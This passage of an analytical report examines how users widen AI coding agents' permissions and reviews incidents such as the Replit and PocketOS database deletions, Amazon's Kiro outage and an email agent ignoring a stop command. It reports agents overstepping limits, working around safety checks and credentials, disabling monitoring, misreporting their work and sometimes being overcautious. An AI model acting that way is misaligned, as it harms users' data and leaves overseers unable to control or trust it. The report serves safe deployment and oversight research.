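Claude Code users hand over more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, they also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.)

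Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This is plausible and would be a sensible way to supervise. However, users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic does not list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start than those who gave up after ten.

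Watching an agent works as oversight only if people keep watching, and few will do so for the length of its longest turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

An agent can also stop on its own to ask the user something. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and asked for approval for an action in only 11%.

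Outside researchers found that the agent asked much less often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. The two studies cover different users and may define a question differently, so neither refutes the other. But a deployer should not assume that the agent will raise most of the doubtful cases.

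### Approved prompts and rejected plans

The figures Anthropic published in August 2026 are the most direct measurements of permission widening so far. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

In one experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted. This is stronger evidence of carelessness than an approval rate of 97%, which is not proof by itself because most requests are probably harmless.

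Comparing permission prompts with plans is still informative because users see both in the same product. A plan describes an aim and a method in ordinary language, and it is easy to change because the work has not begun. A permission prompt often shows one command in the middle of a job. Many of the rejected plans were probably just poor designs, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how much danger people catch, but it does show that users don't habitually approve whatever Claude Code puts in front of them.

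Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some kind of shell command. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. It does not specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Rules that broad would cover 48% of active users in the first case and about 24% in the second.

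The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends this setting, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

The change of default in August has probably reduced the effect of these rules, because auto mode suspends the broadest ones. Those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An engineer who switches to manual mode for sensitive work, as Anthropic suggests, may have forgotten a rule from last spring that lets every Python script run without a permission prompt.

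### How a rule for one script comes to cover every script

UpGuard (2026), a security company, explains how people tend to give an agent unlimited power, which few set out to do. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule that allows them without further prompts. The rule has to cover commands that are similar but not identical, because otherwise it would prevent hardly any prompts.

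Suppose the bookkeeper's agent renames invoices each month by running a short Python script. A rule that allowed only the exact command for June would be useless in July, so she accepts a rule that allows "python" followed by anything. That rule checks only how the command begins. If the agent later writes a script that empties the invoice folder, the rule allows that too, even though she never approved a deletion.

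Some commands can do more than their names suggest. "Find" searches for files, but it also has an option that runs another command on every file it finds. An agent allowed to use "find" can therefore delete files, even though the permission looks as safe as permission to read them.

UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and counted the rules in them.

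| What the settings file contains | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Permission for any "find" command | 29.0% |
| Permission for any deletion with "rm" | 22.2% |
| Permission to fetch from or send to any web address with "curl" | 21.3% |
| Permission to upload code with "git push" | 19.7% |
| Permission to run any Python program | 14.5% |
| At least one rule that denies something | 1.1% |

UpGuard sells security services, and its sample may overstate the problem. Developers usually keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful than most. Some may also have kept their deny rules in another settings file. Still, these factors alone can't easily explain a gap between 22.2% and 1.1%. Users have a reason to write an "allow" rule every time a question annoys them, but nothing reminds them to write a "deny" rule until something goes wrong.

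The more powerful permissions also lasted longer. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, "don't ask again" applied until the end of the session for file edits, but permanently within the project for a shell command. A user could therefore grant permission in January with one command in mind, and it would still apply in December. UpGuard recommends reviewing old permissions periodically, and an expiry date would serve the same purpose for users who forget.

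### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Whether widening does damage depends partly on what replaces the prompts. Anthropic compared real work sessions from May and June 2026, some under manual approval and others in auto mode. Its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

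Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, with a severity of at least 7 out of 10, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Deleting rows from a live database is an example of severity 7. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

This is the only published comparison of the two modes in ordinary work, and it agrees with the experiment on testers. But users chose their own mode, and anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to check production changes personally moves the most dangerous work into manual sessions. That would make manual approval look worse even if people reviewed well. Longer tasks could bias the comparison the other way, because auto mode lets an agent do more in one session and so have more chances to cause harm.

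Grading only flagged sessions creates a separate problem, because the result then depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. In this invented example, both modes are equally dangerous and the systems flag every harmful session.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
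| Sessions flagged | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The last row matches Anthropic's result exactly, although neither mode is safer in that row. Longer sessions could well attract more false alarms. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic has not published how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or what share of all sessions these were. It could settle whether either mode is safer by randomly assigning each new user's default mode for a few weeks and grading a sample of all their sessions.

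### What developers object to

Developers object to agents' finished work much more often than they refuse permission. After 50.2% of prompts in SWE-chat, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back, for example by correcting it or reporting that something had failed.

This is easier to reconcile with the 97% approval rate than it seems, because a single request can lead to many permission prompts. SWE-chat contains about nine tool calls per user message. If every call needed approval and users independently refused 3% of them, about 24% of requests would include a refusal. That is still only half the rate of objections, and the share would be lower in practice because many calls never trigger a prompt. Developers seem to do most of their judging once they can see a result.

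Some problems also stay hidden in the result. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Developers in these sessions pushed back about as often as the others, but their code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, according to an automatic scanner, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues did not assign projects to these ways of working, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of software. But it fits the pattern of hidden choices, because a developer will notice a broken button long before noticing an unsafe database query.

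*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified developers' objections in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. An OpenAI model searched the conversations for episodes where the developer's reaction showed that something had gone wrong, and 16,118 of those it found passed a second check. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

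| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work, for example by claiming success | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.2% |

An episode could belong to more than one category. There were about eight overreach episodes for every 100 sessions. That is well above the 1.3% of tasks estimated earlier from benchmark results, but a session can contain several tasks, and Tang and colleagues counted unrequested additions to the code as well as dangerous acts. In one common form, also seen in Lim and Neo's audits, the developer asked a question and the agent changed the code.

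Agents broke instructions in about 30 episodes per 100 sessions, three to four times as often as they overreached. Some of these episodes were serious, such as unauthorized changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. In others the agent was too cautious, such as when it kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. A deployer who writes a rule in plain language can expect the agent to break it sometimes, either by doing too much or by being too cautious.

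The damage was mostly small. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.4% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. In another, an agent finalised a release without confirmation.

Eleven cases amount to about one in every 1,900 sessions. This is the best evidence from real use that the line holds well enough in coding, where most mistakes are easy to fix. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would still have a case about every two days. The rate is rough because the model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample.

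Tang and colleagues counted only what developers noticed and objected to in the conversation. If an agent read a private file without permission or chose a poor payment provider, and the developer didn't notice, the incident would not have been counted. Among the episodes whose resolution was visible, the agent corrected itself in 3% and needed the developer's objection in 91%. The low rate of lasting damage therefore owes much to developers reading the output, and may not hold for an agent that works unattended overnight.

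When command-line agents, which developers tend to leave alone for longer, did damage, it reached systems outside the project in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents inside a code editor. Over time, the rate of episodes per turn fell. Overreach made up a smaller share of those episodes, while agents breaking instructions or making false reports made up a growing share.

### More tools that can act

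The damage an agent could do also depends on what it can access. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through MCP between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read, analyse or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

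Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer. They rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of these downloads involved the ability to act. These tools make permission rules harder to write. A deployer can require approval for every call to a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, but the same browser tool can be used to look up a train time or to buy the ticket.

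Stein also found that most of the tools that change something serve occupations with medium-stakes decisions, such as running computer systems. Where the stakes were high, the tools usually handled less critical parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorizing prescriptions. Finance was the main exception. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

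These figures describe what developers install, so the 65% is not a share of the actions agents take. Download data existed for only about a fifth of the servers, and Stein had to count each download as one use of every tool in the package. A developer who installs a package to read files therefore also adds to the count for the package's file-deletion tool. The trend towards action is probably still real.

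### What practitioners allow and refuse

Logs rarely show why someone approved an action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| Kind of request | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
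| Any access in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with a clear limit | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |
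| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Practitioners broadly agree on where the line between routine and consequential tasks is, but it doesn't depend only on the kind of tool an agent uses. Nearly everyone is comfortable with letting an agent read, yet most would never let one near sensitive data, such as a file of passwords. A product that lets an agent read anything without asking therefore gives it access to data that most practitioners would keep from it.

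Interviewees also cared whether a request made sense for the task. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed.

Refusing a request can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, and it then stopped asking and carried on. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need to be able to say whether they mean "don't read this password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

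### Reported care and recorded behaviour

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. In response to a more general question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions.

That is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If half of all users read carefully, and careful readers caught most dangerous commands, the rate should have been several times higher. The respondents and the testers were different people, and the testers weren't protecting their own work. Even so, either fewer people read carefully than think they do, or careful reading is not enough to judge a shell command.

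People's accounts of their settings match the records better. About one in five respondents said they never give blanket permission and about one in five said they approve by default, which is compatible with a quarter of sessions starting with the checks off. Among respondents, 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files, while 22.2% of UpGuard's settings files allowed any deletion. The developers who would never allow deletion may be different from those whose files allow it. Users seem to know roughly which checks they have switched off, but less about how well they review the actions that still need their approval.

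They may also overestimate how well they follow the agent's work. Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, although 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Such doubts are reasonable, given how often Tang and colleagues found false reports of success.

In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, read nothing and shipped the code once it passed a test. A third interviewee pointed out that an agent saves no time if its user has to click something every ten seconds.

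Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference, but Claude Code offers its standing rules after repeated approvals. A rule that allows more deletions may suit a user who has approved 20 after checking each one. Claude Code offers the same rule to a user who approved all 20 without reading, because the evidence is the same. The rule then permanently allows deletions that she never decided to allow.

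The approval rate rose from 93%, an earlier Anthropic figure cited by Salerno and colleagues, to 97% in August, which is consistent with fatigue. As users write rules to allow harmless commands, the requests that reach them should on average be more doubtful, so careful reviewers would probably approve a smaller share. But agents may also have become better at proposing sensible actions, and the number of users grew quickly over the same period.

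### How companies limit their agents

Companies that build agents for others have often been stricter than individual developers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If a step means a tool call, a ten-step limit would stop the invoice agent about 12 times per batch.

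These companies gave up some capability to keep control. Many tried an agent on their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is nearby to spot them. Even when the agent served outside customers, such as one that prepared insurance approval requests for clinicians, an expert usually checked its final output.

Pausing for review also caused them little trouble. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said this was still about ten times faster than people doing the same work. A chatbot that has to answer a customer at once can't wait for a supervisor.

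Pan and colleagues found their participants mainly through professional networks and studied agents that had reached users, so their sample probably leaves out firms that set looser limits and failed. Their data also end in November 2025, and some companies have since allowed much longer runs. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving three sets of code changes for him to review.

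Anthropic chose the customers in Vorwerck's article, so they are likely to be satisfied ones. All of them still limit what the agent can do on its own. Nuro's engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Zhou turns off auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and he checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, a manager at the health company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, approves each action by hand when he works on production systems.

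These limits are narrow and easy to explain, and they leave nearly all the routine work to the agent. Nuro and Magnussen have put theirs into settings that apply every time, while Zhou and Kunsman have to remember to change modes.

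## Case reports: small requests with large effects

A limit that exists only in someone's memory or in an instruction typed to an agent can fail at any time. Several of the best-known agent incidents happened when such a limit failed.

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often small requests have large effects. People rarely report the times an agent handled a similar request well. Visible disasters are also more likely to be reported. A founder whose database vanishes will post about it, but a firm whose agent picked a poor payment provider may never notice. The coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied are better evidence of frequency. Incident reports are more useful for working out which safeguard was missing, because the good ones describe each step.

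### Replit: one database for testing and live use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies called SaaStr, was building an app on Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests, and Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission during a code freeze.

The agent ran a database command anyway. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a later message in which the agent identified the command as "npm run db:push". This command runs whatever the project's settings list under "db:push", normally an update to the structure of a database, so, as with "make clean", nobody can tell from the words alone what it will do.

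The agent had noticed that some database searches came back empty. It then had to decide whether this was a fault to repair and whether the database was safe to change. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both testing and live customer data, which SaaStr's team had never imagined.

The agent had direct access to the live data, and only Lemkin's instructions enforced the freeze. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin later tried again to impose a freeze and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze in products of this kind.

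The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit could not restore the database, but he got the data back. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised separate databases, better recovery and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. He also said the agent had lacked the right internal documents (TechTarget). According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, not the live one.

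That separation would have prevented the loss. A permission prompt might not have, because Lemkin would have seen a short command that named no database, and he didn't know that a test could touch live data. He told Fortune that even with what he learned, "the same things would have happened", but that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data. SaaStr also doubts that a planning mode is a real freeze, since the agent can still change things once the user leaves that mode.

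### PocketOS: a token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026 (the AI Incident Database's date), a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS was using Cursor, a commercial coding product, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found that a login credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used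 it to delete the live database and the backups attached to it with a single request, which took nine seconds.

The agent made the repair without asking a person whether a mismatch in a test system justified deleting anything, or whether this volume served only the test system. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the volume was for staging only. A language model will give a plausible reason for its actions whether or not that reason is true, so the explanation is weak evidence of the cause, though a wrong guess fits the steps the agent took.

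One of the agent's written rules, which it quoted afterwards, prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent arguably broke only the spirit of that rule.

Crane does not say which actions Cursor had to ask about. A writer at The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, argues that Cursor asks before every action by an outside tool unless users switch this off, and that the PocketOS team had switched it off. But that argument is about tools connected through MCP, and this agent used "curl", a general command for sending web requests. Users can pre-approve curl too, and about a fifth of the Claude Code settings files that UpGuard collected did so.

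PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered the whole database.

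Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the setup process didn't make clear which to choose and that the easiest option created the broadest token. The narrower tokens mainly restrict which workspace or project software can act in, rather than which actions it can take there. Even a narrower token created to manage the live system's web addresses might therefore have been able to delete the live volume.

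A delay would have been a more reliable safeguard. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. A permission prompt could also have helped, because the request contained the word "volumeDelete". But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so the person reading it would have had to look up what the volume contained.

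### Amazon's Kiro: delete and recreate

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to one of its systems. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. The interruption to customers lasted 13 hours.

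Rebuilding a system from scratch is often a sensible repair because it removes faults that nobody can find. But an engineer would expect to be asked separately whether to do it while customers are using the system.

By default, Kiro asks before taking any action. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

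Amazon rejects the Financial Times's account and attributes the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says this affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving a different AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

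The two accounts of the December disruption are compatible, because the access controls allowed the agent to delete the environment and the agent chose to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted it by hand, but the engineer would have known about the deletion before it ran.

AWS afterwards required peer review for access to live systems and gave staff more training. Peer review would probably have caught this mistake if the reviewer had seen the plan to delete the environment. A reviewer who was asked only whether Kiro could fix a problem would have had much less information to judge by.

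The argument over AI's role in Amazon's outages resumed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

### An inbox that was too long

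Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working from to shut it down.

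Choosing which emails to suggest for deletion takes the same judgment as deleting them. The difference is who makes the final decision, which Yue's instruction had already specified.

The agent had enough access to delete Yue's email, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent lost the instruction during compaction, when software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limit. Claude Code can lose a user's ban in the same way. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember", according to Futurism. That answer doesn't refute her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction.

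Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well for weeks and "gained" her trust. She called moving to the real inbox a "rookie mistake". Her post about it had drawn close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

The trial was a reasonable precaution, but it could not have revealed this fault. A small inbox produces a short conversation, which the software has no need to condense. After weeks of success, she therefore knew a lot about how well the agent sorted email but not whether it would retain her instruction during a longer job.

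Letting the agent read and label emails but not delete them would have prevented the loss. It could have labelled 200 emails "delete?" and left her to delete them. A stop command that worked from her phone would at least have limited the damage.

### Veterans' contracts marked "munchable"

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had a language model review its contracts. A script sent the model the text of each contract, and the model returned an answer. It took no actions, so it was not strictly an agent.

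Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote the script for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, which Lavingia thought impossible to do by hand. He finished a first version on his second day on the job. In the script, he instructed the model to label a contract "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, unless it directly supported patient care.

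The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts that way. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the list and had half a dozen experts examine them. The model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, roughly the first few pages.

The seemingly clerical task of labeling a contract required the model to decide what a hospital can do without and which services the VA's own staff could take over. The instructions did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits". According to ProPublica's analysis of the instructions, the model flagged internet contracts because an internet connection is several steps removed from treating a patient. It flagged more than 500 contracts because staff could supposedly do the work, although Lavingia acknowledged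 that the VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

In another case, the model reviewed a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. It found none of the details it was looking for but flagged the contract anyway, reasoning that nothing proved it was essential.

People made the final decisions. Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review", and the VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff checked each decision several times. ProPublica's reporting casts some doubt on how thorough such checks were. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one internal email limited the defence to 255 characters.

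By June 2025, ProPublica had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analysing blood samples for a research project. It is unclear how far the list influenced these decisions, because many VA employees could not see who had made them. The VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia conceded mistakes and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

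A person already had to approve every cancellation, so another approval step would probably have achieved little. A third label for contracts with too little information would have caught the ceiling lifts. Testing the script on contracts that specialists had already assessed would have revealed how vague the criteria were. The team did change the instructions in response to errors, but according to ProPublica, only when the model had flagged too few contracts.

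### Incidents that AI companies reported themselves

Anthropic has published examples adapted from its internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The agent had to decide what counted as old, and the user may have wanted to remove only the copies on their own computer. It had the access to delete shared branches, and no rule made it check with the user. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone lost work. It designed auto mode to block such a command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

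The request to "cancel my job" was similarly incomplete. The agent could have shown the user the list of jobs and asked which one to cancel.

In two other examples from the log, an agent tried to get around an obstacle. In the first, the agent's login failed, and it searched settings files for other tokens. Anthropic published this example in March 2026, a month before the agent at PocketOS found a token in much the same way. In the second, a command to release new code failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check.

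The request was clearer in Anthropic's near miss over billing data, where the user asked for read-only access. Claude had to choose from the cloud service's ready-made roles, each with its own set of permissions, and it picked the full administrative role. The user could have read the bills with that role and might not have noticed that it also allowed everything else. Claude evidently had enough access to try to grant the role, but auto mode's reviewer stopped it.

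The same reviewer stopped two other actions at Anthropic. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In a long session, it tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 pods (units that run software on a computing cluster), which would have interrupted AI training on hundreds of chips. After each block, Claude found a safer method or asked the user. Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, but they are good evidence that a check can catch a consequential action during ordinary work.

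In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The police marked it as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers a wider set of cases in which Claude acted on real websites without anyone intending it, usually by working around a restriction. A tip cannot be taken back once it is sent, and filling in a web form looks the same on a practice site as on a real one. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which would have prevented any submission made during a test.

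In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

### Five causes

Most of these incidents had more than one cause.

| Cause | Cases | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A vague request | "Clean up old branches"; "cancel my job"; the VA's "patient care" | Show the user which items the agent has picked |
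| A wrong belief about what is shared or live | Replit; PocketOS | Keep test and live systems apart |
| Credentials broader than the task | Replit; PocketOS; AWS; Yue's inbox; the billing request | Give the agent less access |
| A written rule that nobody enforced | Replit; PocketOS; Yue's inbox | Put the rule into software |
| A judgment disguised as processing | The VA contracts | Test on known cases and allow "not enough information" |

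Anthropic distinguishes overreach from honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges what an action will affect. The PocketOS deletion was both, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and it was wrong about what the volume held. The distinction matters less to a deployer than to someone training a model, since using a token without permission to delete volumes prevents both kinds of error.

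In three of the cases, the users had drawn the line in roughly the right place before the agent started. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission, PocketOS had rules against destructive commands, and Yue had asked to approve every deletion. They failed to enforce the line, which is an easier problem to fix than drawing it in the wrong place. Replit announced separate databases within 72 hours, and Railway added its 48-hour delay within days. Both are ordinary engineering measures that work even if the agent misunderstands the user.

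Deciding which safeguards are worth having before an accident is harder than naming the right one afterward. Separate databases and delayed deletion are little trouble for users when nothing goes wrong. But Amazon's peer review takes a second engineer's time whenever someone needs access to a live system, and a permission prompt for every web request would soon bring back approval fatigue.

Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, although their first posts described it as destroyed or possibly lost for good. The rental firms still had to get through a Saturday without their bookings. They needed Railway to undo the deletion quickly, but more than 30 hours later Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

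Restricting the model's access further would have made no difference to the VA contracts, because it had no password, token or tool and could only return text for people to review. It had less power to act than any of the agents, yet it was in effect being used to judge whether a hospital needs someone to maintain its ceiling lifts.

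## Legal tests that separate procedural tasks from decisions

The labels put on the VA's contracts could help decide which contracts were kept, even though labelling them looked like clerical work. Lawmakers also have to separate clerical work from decisions when they regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, because they want stricter rules for the decisions. Some of their tests are based on the type of task the software performs, and others on how much its output affects the result.

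### Four exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, public benefits and border control, that normally count as high-risk. Systems for these uses must meet requirements on accuracy, risk and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system if its maker intends it for one of four kinds of task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of each.

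| Exempt task | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
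| A preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions an official needs | Recommending an outcome in the case |

None of the four applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, health, reliability or similar traits. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

Adding a human approver does not change a system's class either. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, and that oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems rather than grounds for exemption. This is sensible, given how often people in experiments approved dangerous actions.

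The Act's examples of narrow procedural tasks include detecting duplicates. In the Commission's example, software may mark exact duplicates in a visa file but may not hide or filter out documents. Bookkeeping isn't one of the Act's eight areas, but the bookkeeper could apply the same distinction by letting her agent flag a near-duplicate invoice but not delete it.

The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. For example, the Commission exempts software that organises information from CVs in a searchable database. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

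Makers assess their own systems, and must document and register any exemption they claim. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk rules for the eight areas were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission says an amending law has postponed them to December 2, 2027, so the exemptions have no enforcement record yet. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744.

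### How a credit score became a decision

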